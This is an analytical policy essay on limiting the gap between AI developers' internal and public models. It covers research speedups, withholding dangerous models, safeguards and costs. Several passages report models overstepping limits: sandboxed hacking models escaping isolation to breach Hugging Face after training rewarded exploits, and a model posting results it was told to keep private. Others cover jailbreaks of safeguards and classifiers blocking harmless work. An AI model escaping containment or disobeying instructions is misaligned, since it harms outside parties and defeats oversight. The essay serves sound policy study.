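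The prediction could also be wrong in the short term. Slower companies would get the leader's current tools immediately, while any cut in investment would affect only later models, so AI research across the industry could speed up before it slowed down.

Companies could also move their advantage into things the rule doesn't cover. Delaney and Acharya describe an internal Google coding assistant trained on the company's private data. Google's engineers probably gain much more from that training than a rival's would, even if the rival had full access to the assistant. The software around a model can matter just as much, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Internal model transparency would not oblige a developer to share that software.

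Free-riding would probably reduce spending on general-purpose research models a little and shift some of it to private tools. No developer has been subject to such a rule, so there is no direct evidence. An ordinary 90-day cap would do less to weaken the incentive to invest, because the developer would still have exclusive use of each model for three months.

### A toy calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much rivals could gain from better tools. A month of progress means as much research as people would do in a month without AI.

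The leader's internal tools double its pace, so it makes 24 months of progress in a year. Rivals have only public tools, which raise their pace 1.5 times, so they make 18 months of progress. If a cap gave them better tools and raised their pace to 1.9 times, they would make 22.8. The leader's gain over a year is:

*without a cap: 12 × (2 − 1.5) = 6 months*

*with a cap: 12 × (2 − 1.9) = 1.2 months.*

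The gain depends entirely on the difference between the two speeds. If public tools already let rivals work 1.9 times as fast, the cap would add nothing, however useful AI had become.

The example also assumes that everyone has equal computing power. By Kokotajlo's rough rule for how computing power affects research speed, a rival with half the leader's computing power would work at about 72% of the speed it would reach with equal computing power. Its pace would be about 1.1 without the cap and 1.4 with it. The leader would gain about 11 months a year without the cap and 7.6 with it. The cap would still reduce the leader's yearly gain by about three and a half months, but even with the cap, the leader would pull away faster than it did without one in the first example.

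### How much AI speeds up research now

A doubled pace is slightly more than the speedup Anthropic estimated for itself in August. OpenAI has published a lot about how its researchers use AI, but no overall figure for how much faster it makes them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows how quickly that use has grown. Until June, the agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then.

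OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably isn't speeding up as much as these figures suggest. As agents take over some tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks agents do badly, and computing power may become a tighter limit. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. So the loop Stix and colleagues describe has started, but people still do essential parts of it.

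None of this evidence directly compares internal tools with public ones, which is the comparison that matters for a cap. The closest is Anthropic's informal staff poll, which METR considers very weak evidence. If the difference is small, a cap would do little about developers' current leads, and the case for it would depend on what happens as research automation improves.

### When weeks are enough

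For June 2028, the AI Futures model forecasts a research speedup of 2.8 times for insiders and perhaps 2 times for anyone three months behind. At those speeds, the leader in the toy calculation would gain 9.6 months on its rivals in a year while complying with a three-month cap. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will be three to six months behind internal ones, and suggests that insiders' advantage in research speed could grow from 2 times to 60 times.

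The deadline hardly matters at the speeds in *AI 2027*, where an AI called Agent-4 makes algorithmic research 50 times as fast, which is about a year's progress every week. The company would make about 12 years' progress in 90 days, and almost four years' progress in a four-week testing period.

Supporters of a cap can reasonably reply that a capability margin, unlike a deadline, would still limit the gap at that pace, and that progress can't continue at that speed for long. *AI 2027* itself explains that much faster research would reach diminishing returns and physical limits sooner. If the leader reached such a limit, rivals could catch up within weeks or months. But until they did, only the leader would have what it had built, and that might be enough time for a company that intended to abuse its position to do so.

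### Advantages that release leaves in place

*AI 2027* suggests that a rival could stay behind even with the same tools. In its scenario, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027, which gives it more than a public release through an app would. By August, China's leading AI company is still working at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. This outcome is only a judgement, but it fits the economics. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, describes computing power, data and talent as key inputs for AI companies, and finds economies of scale that could concentrate the market further.

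The stolen model does help China, though, which is only two months behind in August and would presumably be further behind without it. American rivals would be better placed than China to use a released model, because in the story they together have about half of the world's computing power. A government could also add the limit on research computing that Kokotajlo has suggested, which would reduce the advantage that a cap doesn't address.

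Useful methods also spread without a cap. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum that reviews the essay of the same name two years later, argues that the essay was wrong to expect secret methods and weights to give a country a lasting advantage. Models that anyone could download came within months of the frontier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek contributed real advances of its own. But this is weaker evidence that rivals could catch up with a leader whose models do most of its research, because AI did much less of the research for most of that period.

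Holding a model back from a company's own researchers might not slow them much either. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work involving Astra to more secure research environments. In the training work it analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A developer that delayed internal use to comply with a cap would probably redirect its chips similarly, and its researchers would carry on with the best model they were still allowed to use.

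### Acting before the deadline

A time-lag cap leaves a company free to use its model in secret until the deadline. A strong hacking model could break into other companies' systems on its first day of internal use. A rule about product releases would also do little to deter someone planning to seize power illegally.

Even so, a cap would make some abuses harder. In the scenario Stix and colleagues describe, the executive's group may gradually come to abuse its position. A group that needed a year would have to release several of its models in that time or break the law, and any colleague who knew when the company had started using a model could report the violation. Defenders would also have tools that were a few months old instead of a year old, which would protect them better against a slow accumulation of power than against a sudden attack.

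### Seeing without being able to object

Outsiders who discover a dangerous lead still need a way to stop it. After the leak in *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the US government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain. Some researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, but the chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring so that the company can continue at almost full speed.

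US government measures widened the internal-public gap in 2026. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the government restricted the public deployment of GPT-5.6 and delayed Fable with export controls. The controls may have delayed internal use of Fable too, but not its development. Officials who know what a model can do may decide that it is safest to keep it from the public.

The best reply is that rivals can respond without anyone's permission. A competitor with good tools and enough computing power can keep up, and its existence makes it harder for the leader to dictate terms to customers or governments. The public and outside researchers can't respond on their own, so their access would be an effective check only if a regulator or court could act on what they found and order the company to stop using the model internally.

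## What if a model is too dangerous to release?

A cap pushes a developer to release its best model, but some models could help people do great harm. An exemption for dangerous models would remove this conflict, but it could also exempt the models that the cap is meant to cover. A better rule would probably let a developer withhold a dangerous model only if its own researchers stopped using it for anything except testing and defensive work.

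### The case for withholding

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a model that a developer held back because of what customers might do with it. According to Axios, 83.1% of the time it reproduced software flaws and showed how to exploit them on the first attempt. It found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for these dangers, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands.

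Fixing a software flaw takes longer than exploiting it, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a way to exploit it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days to give defenders time to do this. Attackers already use ordinary commercial models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

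Withholding a model therefore gives defenders more time. Graham expected other companies to release comparable models within 6 to 18 months, so Anthropic could let defenders use these abilities first but could not keep them from the world for long.

Biological weapons are a stronger reason to withhold a model. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices, but there is no equivalent for people exposed to a new virus. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but says that refusing dangerous biology requests harms defenders less than refusing cybersecurity requests. If those refusals work, a developer can release the model without giving the public its dangerous biology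 abilities. If they fail, the developer can shut the model off but can't take back what someone has already learned from it.

### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic tested whether giving partners a head start helps through Project Glasswing, a limited release of Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May, after about six weeks, that the company and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

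The best results came from organisations that could fix their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in a version two releases earlier. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and 75 of them had patches. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported, which left about 17 unpatched serious flaws for each patched one. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

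Later figures were not much better. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public records nearly five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, the records listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a software maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's records.

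The dashboard had listed 97 patches in May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Even using the higher of the two later totals, maintainers were patching about 100 flaws a month and would need more than twenty years to finish the list. That estimate exaggerates the problem, because many of the findings are minor or mistaken and Anthropic may not know about every fix. Still, a rule that let a developer withhold a model until defenders had caught up might never require its release.

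It is also unclear how much of the benefit required a secret model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. His denial is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's results, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic reported that business customers had used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. The severity of those flaws is unknown, so the figure isn't comparable with the 75 open-source patches, but it suggests that defenders gain a lot from wide access to a slightly weaker model.

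A 90-day cap would have shortened defenders' head start but not eliminated it. The deadline for Mythos Preview would have been May 25, 48 days after Glasswing began. Under the usual convention, a flaw that a partner reported on the project's first day could have stayed secret until July 6. Defenders would have had the full 90 days if Anthropic had given them the model on the same day as its own staff.

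### Misuse next month and misuse in five years

*Beware delaying public deployment* responds to the case for withholding by considering when the misuse would happen. It accepts that, in the near term, delay probably reduces the danger from the first models that could help cause a catastrophe. But it describes the risk from Mythos-level models as "quite low", and so argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training.

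According to the post, the effect of delay is less clear in the medium to long term, roughly one to five years. Regular releases show people what each generation of models can do and let many more defenders use them.

The post suggests that the worst long-term misuse may involve technologies that superintelligent AI has yet to invent. Protection would then depend less on this year's software patches than on how well society had handled the arrival of such AI, and the author believes public access would help with that. The post concludes that delaying release helps prevent misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect in the medium term, and is probably harmful in the long term.

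The post also considers the opposite of a cap, in which developers would keep public models well behind the frontier so that defenders always had better tools than attackers. The author concedes that this may be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term, and perhaps even the long term, but objects that it would be very costly and would require discipline and the cooperation of every leading developer. As Adam Gleave of the safety research group FAR.AI said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

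The reply is weakest on biology. Wider access to a model means more people fixing software, but it doesn't produce many more people able to stop an epidemic. The long-term argument can't make up for this, because it assumes that society gets through the near term without a catastrophe. The author makes an exception for anyone "focused narrowly on human misuse risk on the timescale of weeks-months", but a 90-day cap would operate on that timescale.

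The reply is more convincing for cybersecurity. Anthropic found flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers could fix them, so more secrecy would have done little to protect that software unless someone also paid for more maintainers.

### Is a model safe if the public can't use it?

Withholding a model from the public protects people only if the model is less dangerous inside the company. METR argued in January 2025 that many of the dangers exist before release. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended and sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. A safety test just before public release comes too late to prevent these harms during the preceding months of internal use.

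METR adds that a developer can stop people from using a model, but as long as the weights exist, someone may steal them. It compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which have to be secure long before anyone uses them. METR also acknowledges that secrecy helps, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they haven't heard of. It still considers tests before release necessary to prevent misuse by customers.

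The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders without being released. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got past the isolation and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure, then into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model did most of the hacking. According to CyberScoop, only a few OpenAI staff used that model, and OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the model.

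The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team had seen models under test reach the internet in late May, and that the evaluation continued after an alert in June. OpenAI's technical report also found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for exploiting their environment. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

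Keeping that model away from customers did not protect Hugging Face. But the incident is not evidence that release would have been safer, since customers might have used the same abilities against anyone. The other model involved was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI publicly released the safeguarded version the same month. The incident is stronger evidence about weak isolation and missing safeguards than about the size of the gap between internal and public models.

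Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an earlier case in which an unreleased OpenAI model, known for its mathematics, hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI had told the model to keep those results private. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and then let staff use it again. The public appears to have learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

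"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said in November (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). Axios reported that in August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Withholding a model reduces one serious risk, that a customer will use it to cause harm, because far fewer people have access to an internal model than to a public one.

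### The US restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted public access to three new models, with very different effects on internal use. According to Fortune (2026), an executive order on June 2 had directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release. RUSI notes that the threshold for including a model in the scheme is classified.

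On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government feared that this workaround exposed dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all customers. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to suspend access.

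In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that several weaker public models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order restricted only some internal use. US rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, and the letter lifting the restrictions specifically mentioned such "deemed" exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order didn't cover American employees, though Anthropic didn't say whether they kept access. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so foreign employees could presumably still use Mythos Preview.

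In a milder case, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on June 26 that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose participation OpenAI had shared with officials. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post, cites a report that the administration would approve customers one by one. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders, among others. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. The June announcement mentioned no restriction on OpenAI's own staff, so the company could keep using GPT-5.6 while most customers waited.

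The delay may have helped. Before the public release, the UK's AI Security Institute found ways "within hours" to get round GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards across many kinds of request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI says it dealt with these before releasing the model. It could have done that even if it had kept GPT-5.6 from its own researchers.

A cap would need a rule for models that the government restricts. By June 12, Anthropic's staff had been using models of the Mythos class for 108 days. If American staff kept Mythos 5, removing Fable 5 would have put Anthropic back in breach of a 90-day cap, and the gap would have risen overnight from zero to about 4.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Punishing a company for obeying an order would be unfair. But if a request also paused the 90-day count, a developer that wanted longer exclusive use could encourage officials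 to make one. The law could pause the count only for binding orders, or require the developer to suspend its own research use as well.

### Exempting dangerous models

The simplest exemption would remove the cap for any model too dangerous to release. Mythos Preview would have qualified in April, and Anthropic's researchers could have kept using it indefinitely. OpenAI's research model would also have qualified, because its hacking showed that it was dangerous, even though it caused serious harm without being public. The more capable a model is, the more likely it is to be dangerous, so the exemption would tend to cover the models that could give a developer the largest lead.

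If developers decide for themselves which models are too dangerous to release, they will be tempted to exaggerate the danger. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with critics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and notes that the company released a safeguarded version of Mythos two months after calling the model too dangerous for the public. OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared a flood of misinformation, a concern that Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls overblown in hindsight. Neither case proves bad faith, since Anthropic spent the two months building safeguards and it's easy to misjudge a new technology. But a cap that exempts dangerous models would give developers another reason to exaggerate, because claiming danger would let them keep their best research tool to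 themselves.

Government officials could decide instead, but they have their own interests. A government that wanted a powerful hacking model for its intelligence services might not want anyone else to have it. RUSI warns that companies that negotiate access with a government individually, without a common standard, can easily come under its influence. If the threshold were classified, outsiders also couldn't check whether the danger was real.

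An expiry date would limit the abuse. The exemption might end after 60 days unless outside testers confirmed that the model was still too dangerous to release, even with the best available safeguards. However, a developer with little interest in releasing the model would have little reason to build safeguards quickly, and could keep asking for renewals.

### Counting a limited release as compliance

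A cap could let developers comply by releasing a model to selected organisations. Mythos Preview would then have complied from April 7, day 42 of its internal use. Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to more than 200 companies and governments by early June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. This gives access to many more people than work on frontier models at one company, and it gives defenders a head start.

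The developer normally chooses who gets access to a restricted model. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a security company that had it could build products its competitors couldn't match. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and how anyone left out can appeal.

A developer could comply without reducing its lead. Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners, but the terms limited the model to security work, so their AI researchers couldn't use it to catch up with Anthropic. To serve the cap's purpose, the limited release would have to include outside safety researchers and rival developers, and let them do the same kinds of work as the company's own staff. An independent body could choose the recipients by published criteria. Even then, each new organisation would be another place where someone might steal access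 or misuse the model.

The law would also have to define where a limited release begins. Before Glasswing, Anthropic let a few outside customers try an early version of Mythos. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this programme might already have counted as public deployment under the company's own safety policy. A broad definition of public deployment could add to a developer's safety duties, but it could also help the developer comply with a cap by counting a release to a few customers as public.

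### Releasing with safeguards

A developer could satisfy the cap by releasing the model with its dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and OpenAI planned for Astra. Most people would get most of the benefit, and outsiders could study the model's behaviour. This exception has the best record so far, but it depends on the safeguards working.

Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, outside groups and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours trying to get round its safeguards. By June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic says perfect resistance is probably impossible, so it aims to make such techniques rare and hard to develop. British testers got round GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. Whether it is acceptable to release a model with safeguards should therefore depend on tests of that model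 by someone other than its developer. Government testers can already do some of this, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5.

Safeguards also block honest users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to stop requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier it added in June flagged more ordinary coding work. Any screen for rare events has this problem. Suppose 1,000 of a million coding requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also stops 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests are harmless.

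A developer could keep its lead by setting its safety filter so broadly that outsiders couldn't do serious AI research, and say that it was being careful. An outside tester would have to check how much legitimate work each safeguard stopped as well as how much harm it prevented. A regulator could require a separate safety case for each blocked field and refuse to accept a biology risk as a reason to block work on training runs.

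This option doesn't work if "public" means people can download the weights. Users could then remove the model's trained refusals and run it without the company's classifiers.

### No internal use until release

The strictest rule would bar the developer's own staff from using a model until it was safe enough for the public. This would give the developer good reason to build safeguards quickly, whereas an exemption for dangerous models would let a company keep an exclusive research tool by calling its model too dangerous to release.

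Developers have already taken smaller steps in this direction. OpenAI withdrew its mathematics model from staff after the GitHub incident, and it paused parts of its work on Astra in August because of cyber risk. Both steps were voluntary and temporary, and OpenAI decided when the danger had passed. According to Axios, Anthropic concluded the same month that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

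The main way to abuse a ban would be to hide a model's dangers. A developer that would lose the use of a model by reporting a problem has a reason to rush its tests or avoid looking hard for problems. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that there is heavy commercial pressure to quickly finish any check required before release. She suggests that outsiders assess each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, instead of making release the main checkpoint. Quarterly assessments alone could not enforce a 90-day cap, since a developer could start and finish a period of secret use between two visits, but they would make it harder to conceal a dangerous model for long.

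A complete ban on using such a model would also stop useful work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects before the public had it, and safety researchers can't study a model they aren't allowed to run. A better rule would ban using the model for AI research and ordinary business but allow supervised testing, safety research and defensive security work. Under that rule, Mythos Preview could still have gone to Glasswing's partners in April, but Anthropic's engineers would have had to write their code with Opus until Fable 5 was ready.

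An agency with its own technical staff and access to outside testers should make the decision, with a right of appeal. Otherwise, one official could halt a company's research with 90 minutes' notice, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

The exception for testing would need strict rules of its own, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. OpenAI's research model could have been used in that evaluation even under a complete ban on research and business use. Outside checks on isolation and monitoring would have to begin before the first hacking test, long before any decision about release.

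## What would a cap cost developers, and would it speed up the race?

The biggest loss to a developer would probably be exclusive use of a research tool it had paid to build, which is also what supporters of a cap want. Serving new models and preparing them for release would probably cost the developer less, at least under a 90-day limit, although nobody appears to have published an estimate of any of these amounts. In the short term, a cap that gave rivals full use of the released models would probably speed up the companies behind the leader. It might also slow the leader, but no developer has been subject to such a rule.

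### Serving a model before it is cheap to run

A large model tends to cost most to run when it is new. Over time, engineers find ways to run it on fewer chips, or they train a smaller model that does nearly as well. A cap could force a developer to release the model before its engineers finish this work.

In draft blog posts that leaked in March 2026, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and warned that it would be expensive for customers too. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts said that Anthropic was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. At those prices, an agent that read two million tokens of code and wrote 200,000 would cost a customer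 $30. Anthropic hasn't said what it costs to run the model, so the price doesn't show how much more efficient it had become.

A 90-day cap would have brought the public release forward by only 15 days, so Anthropic would have lost about two weeks of that work. A release-before-use rule would have been a much greater burden, because Anthropic would have had to either sell the model at its February running costs or keep it out of its own AI research until it was cheaper to run.

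Customers bear the running costs if the price covers them. The developer can't pass on a shortage of chips as easily, because it has to take the chips from older products or from its own research. By Kokotajlo's rough rule for computing power, moving a tenth of the research chips to serving customers would slow research by about 5%. That delay would hurt shareholders, and customers would wait longer for the next model. A capability-margin cap might require fewer chips, because the developer could release a smaller model that scored within the margin.

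### Models that were never meant to be products

To release an exploratory model such as Model 2, Anthropic would have to test it, document it, build safeguards for it and support the customers who used it. The system card for Fable 5 alone ran to 319 pages. Much of this work is the same even if few people want the model.

A developer could avoid these costs by retiring the model. As an invented example, suppose preparing a model for release costs $30 million. If another six months of internal use is worth only $10 million, the developer retires the model and loses that amount. If internal use is worth $200 million, it releases the model and pays the $30 million, less whatever it earns from sales. The direct cost is therefore at most that of the cheaper option. It is close to zero for a model that staff hardly use, and highest for one they rely on, as Anthropic's staff rely on Model 2.

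The effect on experiments depends on the type of cap. A 90-day limit would let a team try a strange design for a month and then throw it away. A capability margin would require the team to score a model before anyone worked with it, which could discourage quick experiments. Researchers might also avoid designs that would be hard to turn into products. Developers don't publish how many exploratory models they use or for how long, so outsiders can't estimate how much a cap would affect experiments.

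Customers would bear some of the burden of a hurried release. To launch Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic put the coverage of its safety classifiers ahead of their precision, which it planned to improve later. Some months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to an Opus model. Axios reported that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with the September update. Biologists could still use the Opus model they had before, so the early release didn't leave them with a worse tool, but the new product could switch to a weaker model in the middle of a job.

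### Revenue from earlier release

An earlier release also brings in money sooner. If a new model added $100 million a month in profit, again an invented figure, releasing it 15 days earlier would be worth about $50 million. Sales of the new model would overstate the gain, because some customers would only be switching from an older one.

The extra revenue from earlier release probably wouldn't make up for what the developer would lose, at least by its own estimate. A developer can already release a model early if it would benefit from doing so. If it waits, it presumably values a safer product, lower running costs or a longer research lead more than the lost sales, and a cap would change its behaviour only in those cases. The developer's estimate leaves out any benefit to the rest of society, which is the reason for having a rule.

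Anthropic has already given up substantial revenue to control who uses its models. In September 2025 it barred companies majority-owned by firms in China or other unsupported regions. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* reports that an Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic also had legal and security reasons for the ban, so that sum doesn't measure how much revenue it would give up to protect its research lead.

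### How rivals could use a released model

A rival's engineers could have the new model write their code and run their experiments. They could also copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a large number of questions. Price would do little to prevent this, since a billion tokens of answers would cost $50,000 at Fable 5's launch price, plus the cost of the questions.

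*Beware delaying public deployment* calls this help to rivals "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, because it brings powerful AI closer and shrinks the leader's lead. The author currently guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this downside. For people who fear a concentration of power, a smaller lead is a benefit.

Rivals seem to rely on each other's models. xAI's engineers used Claude through Cursor, a coding tool, until Anthropic cut them off in January 2026. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* quotes an email in which xAI cofounder Tony Wu told staff, "We will take a hit on productivity," and added that the decision would force xAI to develop its own coding products and models. Wu didn't say in the email how large the hit would be.

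The evidence is less clear for OpenAI. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code to test GPT-5 when Anthropic cut them off in August 2025. *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, published by The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to develop competing products. But The American Bazaar describes OpenAI as comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A developer gains much less from comparing two models than from having one write its code, so the dispute doesn't show how much Claude sped up OpenAI's research.

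### Blocks on AI research

With Fable 5, Anthropic began to restrict what work customers could do as well as who could be a customer. At first, the model gave weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) lists the methods in Anthropic's original system card, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the block visible by showing users when an Opus model had taken over, but it kept the restriction, according to The Next Web (2026).

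Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks, perhaps without similar safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a classifier can also stop people who ignore them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also wanted to protect the American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

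Outsiders disagree about the motive for the block. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* infers that Anthropic feared rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, says the motive may be partly competition and partly safety, and considers the block legitimate either way. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares the block to pulling up a ladder, because it makes catching up harder for other companies, academics and open-source developers. The post also warns that the block could hamper safety researchers, because the line between frontier development and other AI research is blurred.

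Such blocks would preserve the gap that a cap is meant to close, whatever the motive for them. At launch, blocked developers got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, a difference of about 4.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or roughly four months of progress at the recent pace.

Blocking this work costs the developer little. Anthropic estimated that the original, hidden version of the block would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to EconoTimes. Those organisations may include most of the rivals a cap is supposed to help. A developer could therefore release its best model, keep nearly all the revenue and still deny competitors the one use that threatens its lead.

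Anthropic's blocks may now extend beyond its Fable models. In November 2026, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology complained that Claude had ended his sessions and moved him from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. He said he had generated training examples with a different, open model and used Claude only to send out tasks and analyse the results. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей* (2026) notes that the story is based on his account and that Anthropic had not commented.

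Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing, but the company in second place could use the model to build a better one. That company would then take the lead and be unable to use its new model for research. The lead would keep passing between companies, and none could use its own leading model to extend its lead.

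### Would AI progress speed up or slow down?

If a cap did give rivals full use of the leader's tools, total research would probably speed up at first. This example uses the invented speeds from the earlier toy calculation, but with three developers of equal size. The leader works at twice the pace of people without AI, and two rivals work at 1.5 times that pace, for a total of 5. With better tools, the rivals reach 1.9 and the total rises to 5.8, or 16% more.

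Supporters of internal model transparency, which would give rivals access on the first day, concede this short-term effect. They also concede that having more companies near the front would make a slowdown harder to agree on. A release would also show rivals what is possible, which could help them raise money. That may not speed them up much if they are already racing as fast as they can.

The opposing prediction is that progress would slow because shared research tools would be less profitable to build. Suppose the leader spends less on its next tool, which raises its pace to 1.7 instead of 2, and its rivals reach 1.6 with the shared version. The total is 4.9, slightly less than without the cap. The leader is 15% slower than it would have been without the cap, and each rival is about 7% faster.

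Both predictions could therefore be right about different companies. The leader's pace matters most for how soon anyone builds a much more powerful system, while the rivals' pace matters most for how many companies have one soon afterwards. The totals also overstate real progress because three companies repeat much of each other's work.

Nobody has estimated how much a cap would reduce spending on research tools. There is a hint in Wu's email that access matters, since losing Claude gave xAI a reason to build its own tools, and regaining access might remove that reason. Sales to ordinary customers would limit the fall in spending, and a 90-day cap would reduce spending less than immediate sharing would.

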